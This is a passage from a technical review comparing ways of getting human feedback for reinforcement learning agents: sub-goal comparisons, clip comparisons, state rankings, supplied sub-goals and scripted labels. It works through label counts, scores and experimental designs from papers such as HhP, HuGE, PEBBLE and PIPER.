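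Clips are hard to compare in some games. In Q*bert, Christiano and colleagues' agent could not get past the first level when trained on human labels, possibly because short Q*bert clips are confusing. In games where points are rare, often neither clip contains a point, and a labeller who judges by points has to rate them equal.

The experience with human labels in Montezuma's Revenge is a better argument for sub-goals. The contractors marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues also noticed that a labeller preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but the agent then got stuck repeating whatever had earned approval. The labeller was in effect trying to tell the agent where to go, which a clip comparison doesn't allow. A sub-goal comparison allows this, and HhP's low-level policy gets its main reward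 for reaching the sub-goal rather than for appearing to head towards it.

### Demonstrations take skill rather than time

Bougie and Ichise also say that HhP uses far less feedback than *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), in which the agent learns from recordings of a person playing as well as from the game's points. For Montezuma's Revenge, they compare HhP's 3,000 questions with the other method's 17,949 pieces of feedback. But each of those pieces is a single recorded step, and a person playing an Atari game produces about 15 steps per second, so the whole recording lasts about 20 minutes, a quarter of the time it takes to answer 3,000 sub-goal questions.

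The recordings for the other games in the comparison are also shorter than HhP's 80 minutes, ranging from about 12 minutes for Private Eye to 64 minutes for Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues found that adding such recordings to clip comparisons typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

The recordings came from an expert game tester, however, and most people couldn't make recordings like them. In the first level of Montezuma's Revenge alone, a player has to time jumps over skulls and past laser gates. Sub-goal comparisons therefore require less skill than demonstrations, but not less time. HhP also scored much higher than the agent trained on demonstrations (19,914 against 4,739 in Montezuma's Revenge), although it had other advantages.

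### What each agent had to work with

HhP scored far higher than the clip-based agents in every game for which Bougie and Ichise list both. They attribute this partly to human guidance at the level of sub-goals. But the agents differed in much more than the question people answered. The original papers show that HhP also had the game's points, a curiosity bonus and a two-level structure, none of which the clip-based agents had. The comparison also includes the curiosity agent from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), which used no human input.

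| Agent | Input from people | Other help | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Gravitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 5,500 clip labels | none | 23 | 256 | not listed |
| Ibarz and colleagues | up to 6,800 clip labels, recorded play | none | 2,829 | 50,159 | not listed |
| *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* | recorded play | game points | 4,739 | 40,908 | 1,693 |
| *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* | none | game points, curiosity | 8,152 | 8,666 | 3,906 |
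| HhP | up to 3,000 sub-goal labels | game points, curiosity, two levels | 19,914 | 68,874 | 3,100 |

Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. withheld the game's points because they wanted to train agents for tasks that have no score. Ibarz et al. also blanked out the score on the screen so that the agent couldn't read it. An agent like HhP's, which earns points for picking up a key, has much less need for a person to tell it that the key matters.

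Some of the clip-based scores probably don't reflect human labels. Christiano and colleagues did not test Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues ran the same kind of agent on both games with scripted labels and saw no progress, which fits the scores of 23 and 256 in the first row. The scores in the second row are close to the 3,000 and 52,000 that Ibarz and colleagues report for an agent trained on scripted labels and recorded play. Bougie and Ichise also list a score of 142 for this method in Solaris, which Ibarz and colleagues did not include. The agents of Ibarz and colleagues trained for 50 million steps, while HhP trained for 100 million.

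HhP's other experiments don't compare sub-goal labels with clip labels. On the robot-arm tasks, the methods it was compared with learned from demonstrations or without human input, and on MiniGrid, Bougie and Ichise varied only the number of questions. When they removed human preferences from HhP, its final scores fell, which shows that sub-goal labels help a two-level agent, but clip labels might have helped the same agent just as much.

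No experiment in the paper changes only what people are asked to compare. A fair test would use two identical agents with the game's points, curiosity and a two-level hierarchy. One group of people would compare sub-goals for the first agent, and another would spend the same number of minutes comparing clips for the second. Any difference in scores would then be due to what people compared.

### Where HhP lost

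Gravitar is the only game in which HhP lost to another agent on Bougie and Ichise's list. It lost to the curiosity agent, which used no human labels.

The original curiosity paper makes HhP's result look weaker still. It also reports scores for PPO, a standard one-level agent that learned from the game's points with no curiosity bonus. PPO scored 3,426 in Gravitar, which also beats HhP, but Bougie and Ichise list only 1,826 for it. The original paper's PPO scores are also higher in Solaris (3,387 against 1,021) and Montezuma's Revenge (2,497 against 1,259). With the higher scores, HhP's lead over PPO shrinks from about 3,000 points to 600 in Solaris but remains very large in Montezuma's Revenge.

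Practice time explains at least part of this. The agents in the curiosity paper trained on 1.97 billion frames of each game, or roughly 490 million steps, nearly five times as many as HhP. In a simulator, where agents can easily practice for longer, extra training could provide everything that 80 minutes of a person's time did. Human advice may still be worthwhile in Gravitar if practice is limited.

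### Fewer clips for the same behaviour

Trajectory comparisons also take less human effort now than in the experiments that Bougie and Ichise used for comparison. *PEBBLE* (2021) was an early improvement that kept the same question but made better use of each answer. The agent first explores without any labels, so the first clips a person sees already show varied behaviour. It also stores all its past experience and recalculates the reward for every stored step whenever the preference model changes, so one new label can change what the agent learns from everything it has done so far.

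With 1,400 scripted labels, this agent matched one that had access to the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its own true-reward equivalent with up to 2,100 labels. The researchers also labelled one-second clips themselves, and taught a one-legged simulated robot to do a backflip with 50 labels. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 to teach the same robot a backflip. Both teams judged the result by watching it, so the 18-fold reduction is approximate, but it is larger than the four- to sixfold reduction that HhP's figures imply for sub-goals.

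In another test, an agent trained on a hand-written reward got the top score by walking on one leg. With 200 human labels, it learned to walk on both. A sub-goal such as "ten metres further on" could not have corrected the one-legged gait, because the agent can reach that point with either gait.

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, try to make the question easier as well. If a robot arm hardly moves in either clip, or moves the same way in both, a person has little to go on. Their program starts with random pairs of clips and filters them in two steps:

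1. It keeps the pairs with the most movement. To measure this, it estimates how tightly the positions of the robot's hand cluster in each clip.
2. From these, it keeps the pairs whose movements differ most in direction. It represents the main direction of each clip as an arrow of length 1 and calculates d = v₁ · v₂, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. It picks the pairs with the lowest d.

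The published formula has a weakness because its technique for finding the main direction identifies a line but not which way the hand moved along it. A clip of the hand moving left and one of it moving right could therefore get a d of 1, as if they were the same, although a person could very easily tell them apart.

The agent also gets a bonus for visiting places it has rarely been that resemble those in the labelled clips. On six simulated tasks, such as opening a window or unlocking a door, the best version succeeded 97% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the best competing method and 53% for PEBBLE. Each task used 250 to 1,000 labels. In the door-locking task, 250 labels were enough for nearly 100% success, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

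A script answered every question in these experiments, and no pair is harder than another for a script. The results therefore show that the agent learns more from clips with clear, distinct movements, but not that people compare such clips faster or more accurately. Accuracy could matter a lot, because performance dropped sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong.

### Recent trials with people

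Some recent work does use human labellers, though often very few. In *CLARIFY* (2025), which deals with clips that are hard to tell apart, the researchers labelled 1.5-second clips themselves and used 20 or 100 labels per run. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, 100 labels take five to eight minutes. However, people who design a method know what it needs, so they don't represent ordinary users well.

Five volunteers compared pairs of clips for *Residual Reward Models* (2025) after a short practice round. The screen showed each clip's true score to help with close calls. In some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. A script would have picked the higher-scoring clip every time, so results from scripted labels may not carry over to people.

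*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses scripted labels for its main results and includes a separate check on crowd labels. The paper suggests that people in a crowd may have conflicting preferences, which methods designed for a single labeller have trouble capturing.

*CRED* (2026) showed robot routes as arrows on a picture of the scene, and 25 people recruited on a university campus compared them, with six comparisons per task. Participants didn't have to watch clips, which removes one reason sub-goals might be quicker to compare than trajectories. They could still see the route, including whether it passed too close to a vase.

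*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lets people compare groups of behaviours at once. Participants who use reinforcement learning in their daily work gave 86.7% more preferences in 21 minutes with this tool than in 21 minutes of comparing ordinary pairs. If the same gain applied to the contractors' 3 to 5 seconds, each preference would take 1.6 to 2.7 seconds, and the lower figure equals HhP's average. The trial was too small to claim statistical significance, and its participants were much more skilled than non-experts.

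### Ratings turned into comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses recordings from an earlier study instead of asking people to make comparisons. In that study, 50 people watched an agent learn and continuously rated its behavior on a scale from −1 to 1. Each person spent five minutes on a bowling game and ten minutes on each of two search games, in which the agent had to find a treasure or another player.

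People's standards drift over such a session. They may reward an agent for exploring at first, then mark it down for the same behaviour later because they now expect it to head for the goal. Ji and Chen therefore compare ratings only within windows of ten ratings, which cover five seconds. If a person rates one moment at 0.6 and another, three seconds later, at 0.2, the program records a preference for the first. If the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the range, it records a tie.

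At two ratings per second, ten minutes produce 1,200 ratings and about 10,800 such pairs. In the same time, a person could answer 375 questions about sub-goals or 120 to 200 about clips. The pairs overlap heavily, so they contain no more information than the 1,200 ratings they come from, but the person doesn't have to stop to answer questions.

The agents continued to train after the people had left. With ratings from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, this method did better than predicting the ratings directly. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the treasure game. Ji and Chen also combined all 50 preference models by voting on each pair. Voting worked about equally well with either group, and in both search games it beat a reward written by experts. It makes the result depend less on any one person's skill, but it takes 50 people ten minutes each, or more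 than eight hours of human time. As in HhP, the agents also received a reward from the game itself.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives and tick the reasons for their choices, such as a safe distance from obstacles or a smoother path. Both drives in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, so the labels were only about how to reach the goal. The preference model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. Adding its scores to the task's own reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%.

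### Minutes of human time as the measure

Quick answers save human time only if they teach the agent enough. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares preferences with a simpler type of feedback that takes less time per answer. It reports the average time for each type and plots performance against minutes of human time instead of the number of answers. After 20 minutes of human time, the agents trained on preferences performed considerably better. A similar graph for sub-goals and clips would make HhP's 1.6 seconds easier to interpret.

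People can also answer quickly and still find the work tiring, so speed alone doesn't measure effort. In the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions*, participants compared robot trajectories, ten for each task, and then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort and frustration. They also rated how easy the questions were and how well they understood their purpose. Bougie and Ichise measured speed, skipped questions and disagreement, but did not use a workload questionnaire.

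The table brings together the label counts for one training run and who supplied the labels.

| Work | Labels per run | Who answered | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 700; 5,500 | mostly contractors | simulated robots; Atari |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 1,133 to 6,800 | mostly a script, some contractors | Atari |
| *PEBBLE* | 400 to 1,400; 50 to 200 | a script; the researchers | simulated robots |
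| *CLARIFY*, trials with people | 20 or 100 | the researchers | simulated robot arm |
| Ni and colleagues | 250 to 1,000 | a script | simulated robot arm |
| Ji and Chen | 5 or 10 minutes of ratings per person | 50 people | bowling and search games |
| Nayak and colleagues | 350, with reasons | people | simulated off-road driving |
| HhP (sub-goals) | 50 to 200; 156 on average; up to 3,000 | three people | MiniGrid; lifting a box; Atari |

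On robot-arm tasks, HhP used 156 labels, while Ni and colleagues used 250 to 1,000, and each HhP label probably took less time. But HhP also received a reward whenever the box reached its target, while Ni and colleagues' agents had to learn the goal from the labels alone.

Of the newer trajectory methods in the table, only PEBBLE has been compared directly with a sub-goal method. Zhou and colleagues ran that comparison with scripted labels, and their agent had several other advantages. Ni and colleagues tested their method against five others, all of which learn from trajectory comparisons. Ji and Chen compared their method with direct ratings and with agents that had no human help, and Nayak and colleagues compared theirs with an agent that had only the task's reward. None of these studies included Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where HhP's lead was largest, so the trajectory results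 for those two games still date from 2018.

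## Crowd and robot trials: ranking, picking and supplying sub-goals

Only four people supplied labels in the original HhP experiments, and every agent trained in a simulator. HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), a related method, has been tested more widely, with 109 labellers and a physical robot. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) ask people which of two states the agent has reached is closer to the goal. The answers affect only where the agent explores next. People can also help by picking the next state directly, supplying sub-goals before training starts, or demonstrating the parts of a task that the agent gets wrong. These types of help require different amounts of input and knowledge.

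### Ranking states the agent has reached

HuGE needs a goal from the start, given as a state or a picture, such as a kitchen with three particular doors open. The agent records the states it visits. A person sees two of them and says which is closer to the goal, or skips the question. "Closer" means that less of the task remains, so the better state may be further away in a straight line. HuGE's labellers judge the agent's progress, unlike HhP's, who judge where it should go next.

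A neural network, the *goal selector*, learns from these labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each visited state s a score f(s, g) for its closeness to the goal g. The program then picks a visited state for the agent to return to, which the researchers call a *breadcrumb*. The probability of picking s is

P(s) = exp(α × f(s, g)) / Σ exp(α × f(s′, g))

where the sum runs over all visited states s′, and α controls how far the program trusts the scores.

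Suppose the agent in Four Rooms has visited three states on its way to the top right room, with invented scores of 0, 1 and 2:

| Visited state | Score | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 33% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Bottom left room | 1 | 33% | 24% | 5% |
| Top left room | 2 | 33% | 67% | 95% |

When α is 0, the program ignores the labels. When α is 3, it almost always sends the agent to the top left room, which is next to the goal.

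The published paper mixes two sign conventions. Its training formula gives the closer state the higher score, but its selection formula puts a minus sign in front of the score. A program that followed both would send the agent back to the starting point 67% of the time when α is 1. The plus sign used here appears in the first author's master's thesis (Torné Villasevil, 2023), also titled *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, which describes an earlier version of the method.

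One round of training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a breadcrumb.
2. The agent heads for it until it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time.
3. The agent then moves at random, which may take it somewhere new.
4. The program applies hindsight relabelling to the record, and the policy learns to copy the actions that led to each state the agent reached.
5. Every so often, people rank more pairs and the goal selector retrains.

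HuGE has no separate high-level policy. The goal selector chooses sub-goals during training, and afterwards the agent receives the final goal and pursues it without sub-goals.

### What wrong answers do

HhP adds people's preferences to the reward, so a persistent mistake can change what the agent tries to do. In HuGE, labels affect only which experiences the agent collects. Torne told MIT News that with a reward learned from people, "the agent would take the reward function too seriously".

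If mistaken labels reverse the scores in the example, then with α at 1 the program picks the top left room 9% of the time instead of 67%. The agent then needs 11 attempts on average, rather than 1.5, to explore from there. When it does, the policy learns just as much from that attempt as it would have with correct labels. With α at 3, the average rises to more than 400 attempts, because a higher α makes the program rely more heavily on the labels, even when they are wrong.

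Torne and colleagues conclude that wrong or missing labels slow the search, but the policy still converges on the optimal solution. They support this with experiments rather than a proof, and the conclusion depends on several conditions.

HuGE requires a goal specified separately from the labels, so its labellers can't mislead the agent about what to achieve. The agent would not have this protection in a task such as a backflip, where people's labels are the only description of the goal.

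The agent must also keep finding new states. Any visited state can become the breadcrumb, but the agent must be able to return to it and then explore at random. When Torné Villasevil removed the random exploration, the agent failed because it visited fewer and fewer new states as its policy converged.

The method also requires enough time for the extra attempts. A simulated agent can make ten times as many, but this may be impractical for a robot that already needs 20 hours. Calling the result "optimal" may also be too strong, since a policy that copies whatever actions once led to a state may copy detours too.

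HuGE handles the broken vase a little better than HhP. Its labellers see states that the agent reached, so they can rank a picture showing a broken vase lower, and the goal can include an intact vase. They still miss damage outside the picture, or a jerky ride that leaves no trace.

### Noisy, coarse and hostile labels

The researchers tested how well HuGE works with bad labels in Four Rooms, where a script ranked states by their distance to the goal. They added random noise of size 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1 to those distances. The whole journey is about 1.6 units long, and neighbouring rooms are about 0.5 apart. If the noise is independent for each state, noise of 0.3 makes the script rank two neighbouring rooms wrongly about 12% of the time, and noise of 1 about 36% of the time. The agent took longer as the noise grew, but it still learned the task at every level. With the most noise, the goal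 selector gave high scores to three separate areas, only one of which was the goal. An agent that used those scores as its reward could have settled in a wrong area, while HuGE's agent learned to reach all three.

In another test, the script answered only when two states differed by at least a set distance. With that distance at 0.5 units, it could do little more than tell the rooms apart, roughly as a hurried person might. The agent still made progress, but much more slowly. The agent also reached the goal when the researchers stopped training the goal selector partway through, though it took longer the earlier they stopped.

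Torné Villasevil also tried deliberately misleading labels that directed the agent to the room before the final one, and the agent still reached the goal. This was a fairly mild test, since the labels led the agent most of the way. Labels that led it into a distant dead end would be a harder one.

### Six simulated tasks

Torne and colleagues compared HuGE with other methods on two navigation tasks and four robot-arm tasks. In the kitchen task, an arm has to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, in that order. In Bandu, it has to build a small castle from four oddly shaped pieces. A script supplied the labels. The table shows the average distance from the goal after training, over four runs. The units differ between tasks, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

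| Task | HuGE | Hindsight relabelling, no labels | Picking the next state | "Human Preferences" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| Pushing a puck round walls | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 11.28 | 3.43 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.63 | 12.54 |

HuGE finished closest to the goal in every row. The agent without labels practised only what it could already do, and in a small test maze it learned to walk into a wall. However, the script's scoring function contained the correct order of the steps in the kitchen and the two building tasks, much like the script that Zhou and colleagues wrote for MENTOR. A standard one-level agent that used the same scoring function as its reward did about as well as HuGE in the maze and nearly as well in Four Rooms, but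 failed at both building tasks.

The baseline in the "Human Preferences" column adapts Christiano and colleagues' method, but neither the paper nor its appendix specifies whether the labels compared trajectories or single states. Its preference model also received no information about the goal, and its policy learned through ordinary reinforcement learning instead of hindsight relabelling. The results therefore support using labels to guide exploration rather than as a reward, but they don't show whether people should compare states or trajectories, which the HhP experiments didn't test directly either.

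### The crowd

In the crowd study, 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries ranked pairs of pictures of the simulated kitchen. The researchers describe them as non-experts, but recruited them from the collaborators' acquaintances and report no test of their skills. Nearly half were aged 18 to 24, and 43 had a graduate or professional degree. Participants first read a short description and watched a video of the finished task, then saw a few example questions. They did the ranking on a phone or computer whenever it suited them, while the agent trained.

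HuGE suggested 30 labels per person, which took less than two minutes on average, or under 4 seconds per label. HhP's practised labellers took 1.6 seconds per label, and comparing clips takes 3 to 5 seconds. These figures don't show that newcomers rank pictures of a kitchen faster than they compare clips, although HuGE did not require the hour of practice that HhP's labellers had.

The crowd gave 2,678 labels, or about 25 each. At 4 seconds per label, that is about three hours of work. The agent trained on these labels learned faster than one trained on scripted labels or one trained on 1,670 labels from four people. (The thesis gives 1,600 labels from six people for the smaller group.) Torne and colleagues suggest that people's labels may contain more information than their simple scoring function, and that a wider variety of labellers does no harm. The second conclusion is reasonable, but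 the crowd also gave 60% more labels than the small group, so its advantage may have nothing to do with variety.

All three agents started with five demonstrations of the task. These taught the policy its first movements, and they can also train the goal selector, because a later state in a successful demonstration is usually closer to the goal than an earlier one. A demonstration with n steps yields n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. An attempt in the kitchen can last 100 steps, so five full-length demonstrations would yield 25,250 comparisons, more than nine times as many as the crowd gave. However, the demonstrations cover only five paths, while the crowd judged states from the agent's own attempts, including its mistakes.

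The demonstrations alone would not have been enough. In the simulated tests, an agent that only imitated five demonstrations ended up 11.38 units from the kitchen goal, hardly better than the agent without labels. Adding scripted rankings cut the distance to 0.87. HuGE also learned the kitchen task without any demonstrations, but it needed more practice. The crowd study therefore shows that untrained people can provide most of the teaching after a handful of demonstrations, but not that they can teach the kitchen task without any.

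Two smaller trials did start from scratch. Two people gave 660 labels for Four Rooms, and four people gave 2,780 labels for pushing a puck around walls. The program requested 20 labels after every 50 attempts and continued without them if nobody answered within 30 seconds. The agent learned both tasks, whereas the "Human Preferences" agent failed in Four Rooms with the same number of human labels.

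### The robot

The physical robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm. In the first task, it had to pick up socks and put them in the right place. One person gave about 130 labels over 20 hours of training according to the paper's main text, or 30 hours according to its appendix and the thesis. In the second task, the robot learned to draw the letter U on an erasable board, with 150 labels from one person over six hours. Both tasks began with five imperfect demonstrations.

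At 4 seconds per label, the person spent nine or ten minutes answering questions in each task. Someone also had to give the demonstrations and set up automatic resets after each attempt. A mechanism pulled the socks back to their corners, and a script made the arm wipe the board.

The robot received only small images, so it could not easily measure whether it had reached a breadcrumb. The researchers trained a network to recognise when two images were only a few steps apart, using the time between images in the robot's own record. The network needs no human labels and replaces the kind of hand-made test that Bougie and Ichise list as a limitation of HhP.

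Drawing was difficult because every stroke leaves a mark and one wrong movement spoils the picture. Most random exploration therefore produces drawings of little use for learning. The researchers had to keep the random part of each attempt short and let the robot extend its good drawings slowly. Success was also hard to measure without a scoring rule, so two people rated the drawings out of ten.

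These trials show that a robot can learn from real images with very little labelling. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the labels, because the researchers reported no results for a robot that practised for the same time without them.

### Fewer labels or less practice

In Four Rooms, the researchers varied how often they collected labels, from after every attempt to once every 500 attempts. Collecting labels more often shortened training but used more of them in total. As with MENTOR, extra labels are more useful on a robot than in a simulator, because twenty seconds of a person's labelling may save an hour of robot time.

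Batch size matters less. Batches of five labels worked about as well as batches of 20 or 100, though one label at a time was much worse. With questions after every 50 attempts, 1,000 attempts would take 400 labels in batches of 20 but only 100 in batches of five. The human trials used batches of 20, so they may have collected several times more labels than they needed.

### Picking the next state

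In dynamical distance learning, an earlier method, a person looks through all the states the agent has reached and picks the best one to continue from, rather than ranking two states. The agent heads for that state until the person picks another.

Torne and colleagues compared ranking and picking in Four Rooms, with a script answering both kinds of question. Ranking needed 40% fewer labels than picking when the program asked every 15 or 100 attempts, and 59% fewer when it asked every 500, which they summarise as about half. Picking failed outright in two of four runs when the program asked every 100 attempts, and in three of four when it asked every 500.

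This is probably because the program learned a general rule from the rankings but used each pick only once. When the agent enters a new room, the goal selector can use that rule to predict which part is promising. With picks, the goal stays fixed and the agent has to wait for the next answer.

So the test shows the value of learning a model from the answers more than the value of ranking itself. Picking the best of ten states can give nine comparisons, while ranking a pair gives only one, and a program could train a goal selector on all nine. Nobody has tested that version against HuGE. It might need fewer answers than ranking, but each would take longer because the person has to look at ten pictures instead of two.

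### Supplying sub-goals in advance

People can also name the sub-goals before training begins. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked ten people, half of them computer science graduate students, to mark two sub-goals on a map of Four Rooms and to do the same for Pinball, in which the agent pushes a ball past obstacles. Five others, all amateurs in computer science, wrote down how a robot arm should pick up a box and move it.

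The program turns the sub-goals into extra reward. It keeps a value Φ, equal to η times the number of sub-goals the agent has reached so far in the right order, and at each step it adds

F = γ × Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

In Four Rooms, η was 0.01, γ was 0.99 and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. Reaching the first sub-goal added 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 to the reward. Each step after that subtracted 0.0001, until the second sub-goal added 0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.0098. In a long attempt these gains and losses cancel almost exactly, so they speed up learning without changing which policy is best. A badly chosen sub-goal should therefore waste the agent's time without permanently misleading it, as with a wrong label in HuGE.

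The method is sensitive to how Φ and η are set. When the researchers raised Φ only while the agent stood on a sub-goal, the agent lost the bonus as soon as it moved on. In Four Rooms, the agent then needed 376 episodes on average to learn a route of 50 steps or fewer, compared with 36 for the version above. A poor choice of η also did harm, so someone has to tune it.

The table compares people's sub-goals with random ones and with none.

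| Task and target | People's sub-goals | Random sub-goals | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms: episodes until 50 steps or fewer | 36 | 38 | 54 |
| Pinball: episodes until 1,000 steps or fewer | 64 | 72 | 101 |
| Robot arm: rounds of training until 60% success | 75 | 175 | 110 |

People's sub-goals led to faster learning than random ones by a statistically significant margin only in the robot task, and only at this threshold. In Four Rooms, Okudo and Yamada also found no significant gain in speed over having no sub-goals. The difference between 36 and 54 episodes is about ten times its standard error, so it probably missed significance because their test also included the faulty version of the bonus, whose results varied enormously.

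They explain the pattern by how likely a random state is to be useful. About 65% of the random sub-goals in Four Rooms lay on a best route, compared with roughly 20% in Pinball and none in the robot task. Bougie and Ichise likewise found that random sub-goals did the most harm when a robot arm had to lift a box. Human knowledge helps more in tasks where few states are useful as sub-goals.

All five people in the robot task gave the same two sub-goals: move to where the hand can grasp the box, then grasp it. In a preliminary trial, some people said they didn't know how to teach a robot, so the researchers asked them to teach it as they would teach their child. A phrase such as "grasp the box" also has to be turned into a condition on the robot's measurements so that the program can check it. Okudo and Yamada assume that naming sub-goals is easier than demonstrating a task, but they did not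 measure the effort and say that a further study should.

People may also supply sub-goals that don't help. Ma, Vo and Leong (2023), in *Human-AI Collaborative Sub-Goal Optimization in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a household robot that is told to cook dinner and given "turn off the TV" as a sub-goal. Their program learns the probability that each supplied sub-goal is useful and gradually stops choosing those that aren't. In simulated mazes, it learned faster than two other hierarchical agents, even when the list contained confusing sub-goals. The program can't add sub-goals that are missing from the list, and no people took part in the experiments.

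### Demonstrating only the parts that fail

The method in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Shen, 2018) requires much more skill from the human. An expert first demonstrates the whole task once or twice and marks the states that almost every good attempt has to pass through, such as the doorway between two rooms. The agent then tries to get from each of these states to the next. If it takes more than the minimum number of steps plus an allowance of 5 to 20, the expert demonstrates only that part. The agent infers a reward function from the demonstrations and its own failures.

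If a car takes 100 steps to reach a parking space and fails only in the last 20, the expert demonstrates only those 20. In three grid worlds and a parking simulator with about 5,000 states, demonstrating only the failed part generally took fewer steps than demonstrating the whole task again. Random sub-goals worked in the smallest grid but not in the next larger one, where they more often missed the doorways.

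A person chose the sub-goals, but a shortest-path algorithm produced the demonstrations, so the experiments don't measure human effort. The algorithm can also supply the minimum number of steps, which nobody would know exactly for a real car. Counting steps understates the effort the method requires, because the parts where the agent fails are likely to be the hardest to demonstrate.

### What each request demands

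| Request | What the person has to do | Who answered | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | recognise which of two states is further along | 109 people; groups of one to four | 130 to 2,780 labels |
| Picking | find the best of many visited states | a script | about twice as many labels as ranking |
| Supplying | plan the task in advance | ten people; five people | two sub-goals per person |
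| Demonstrating failed parts | plan the task and perform its hardest parts | one or more experts for the sub-goals, an algorithm for the demonstrations | one or two full demonstrations, then partial ones |

None of these studies tried two kinds of request with the same people, so they don't show which kind takes the least effort. Supplying sub-goals seems to take the least when the task is simple and has a clear map. Each of Okudo and Yamada's participants marked two points in Four Rooms, while HuGE's labellers answered 660 questions in a similar maze. Ranking has the advantage when people can recognise progress but can't easily describe it in terms a program can check, as with a half-finished drawing.

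As in HhP, people can rank or pick only what the agent has already reached, but they can supply a sub-goal before it has moved. The five demonstrations in the crowd and robot trials made up for this limit on ranking and picking by showing the agent the difficult steps at the start, but someone had to be able to perform those steps.

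## Experiments that replace the human labeller

A person answering questions about sub-goals can tell the agent how the world works ("get the key first") or what they want ("go to the kitchen, not the workshop"). HhP's scripted labeller had no outside source for either kind of information, and in most games the agent did clearly worse with it than with people. Some researchers have since calculated labels from whether the agent succeeded, and others have asked a language or vision model for them.

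### Labels from the agent's own success

Singh, Suttle and colleagues (2024), in *PIPER*, train a two-level agent on preferences without asking anyone, because they consider it impractical to collect enough human answers. The high-level policy picks a new sub-goal every k steps. The program takes two series of these choices from the agent's record and scores each choice by where the agent is when the k steps are up:

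r = 0 if the agent is within a small distance of the final goal, and −1 otherwise

The series of sub-goals with the higher total score wins the comparison. In PIPER's maze task, an attempt lasts 225 steps, and the high-level policy picks 15 sub-goals, one every 15 steps. An attempt that first reaches the goal during the tenth sub-goal and stays there scores −9, while one that never reaches it scores −15. A preference model learns from these labels using the Bradley-Terry formula and provides the high-level policy's reward.

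Early in training, almost every attempt scores −15, so almost every pair is a tie. PIPER therefore applies hindsight relabelling to the comparisons. The program picks a state that the agent passed through in one of the two series, treats it as the final goal and compares the series again. For example, if one attempt reached the bottom left room and the other never left the first room, placing the goal in the bottom left room makes the first attempt the winner. This sped up training a lot when the task was to pick up or push a block, but only a little in the maze and the kitchen.

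The agent could train directly on the reward that produces the labels, but Singh and colleagues use comparisons because a two-level agent's stored experience goes out of date. Its memory may contain a record of choosing the doorway and earning nothing because the low-level policy could not yet get there. That record makes a good sub-goal look bad even after the low-level policy has improved. PIPER replaces the stored rewards with the preference model's current scores, which the researchers say do not depend on the low-level policy. This is overstated, because each label depends on where the low-level policy took the agent, so an early label can undervalue the doorway just as an early reward can.

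### Keeping sub-goals within reach

The high-level policy may still choose sub-goals that the low-level policy cannot reach. PIPER discourages this by adding a term to the score of each choice:

r_total = r + α × V(s, g)

Here V(s, g) is the low-level policy's expected total reward when it pursues sub-goal g from state s. The policy receives −1 for every step it spends away from its sub-goal, so a sub-goal five steps away has a value of about −5, and one it never reaches has a much lower value. MENTOR's distance limit has the same purpose, but PIPER works without a separate network to estimate distances.

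The researchers set α between 0.000001 and 0.0001, depending on the task. In the maze it is 0.00001, so a 100-point difference between the two series on each of the 15 sub-goals would change the total by only 0.015, while one extra trip that ends at the goal changes it by 1. The term therefore works as a tie-breaker, favouring the series with easier sub-goals when both did equally well. Without it, success rates fell considerably for picking up and pushing a block, and slightly in the other tasks. When α was too large, the agent learned degenerate solutions, presumably because the easiest sub-goal is the place where it already stands.

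In the five tasks, a simulated robot arm has to move its closed hand through a random four-room maze, pick up a block, push a block, fit a hollow block over a post, or open a microwave. Over five runs of each task, the researchers report success rates above 50% for their method, while most of the other methods made no significant progress. A method with hand-designed movements did better in the maze. A one-level agent with a detailed hand-written reward did better in the maze and at pushing, but failed to open the microwave.

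One comparison partly tests whether asking about sub-goals helps. PIPER did much better than a one-level agent that learned from the same kind of success-based labels. This comparison is fairer in one respect than MENTOR's comparison with PEBBLE, because both agents used hindsight relabelling. But the two-level structure alone could still explain the difference.

The paper also reports that PEBBLE with "actual human preferences" did poorly on every task. This is weak evidence against human labels, because that agent also had only one level. It is unclear whether people were involved at all, since the paper describes the agent as a baseline with a hand-designed reward and does not say how many people answered or how many labels they gave.

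### Training the policy directly on the labels

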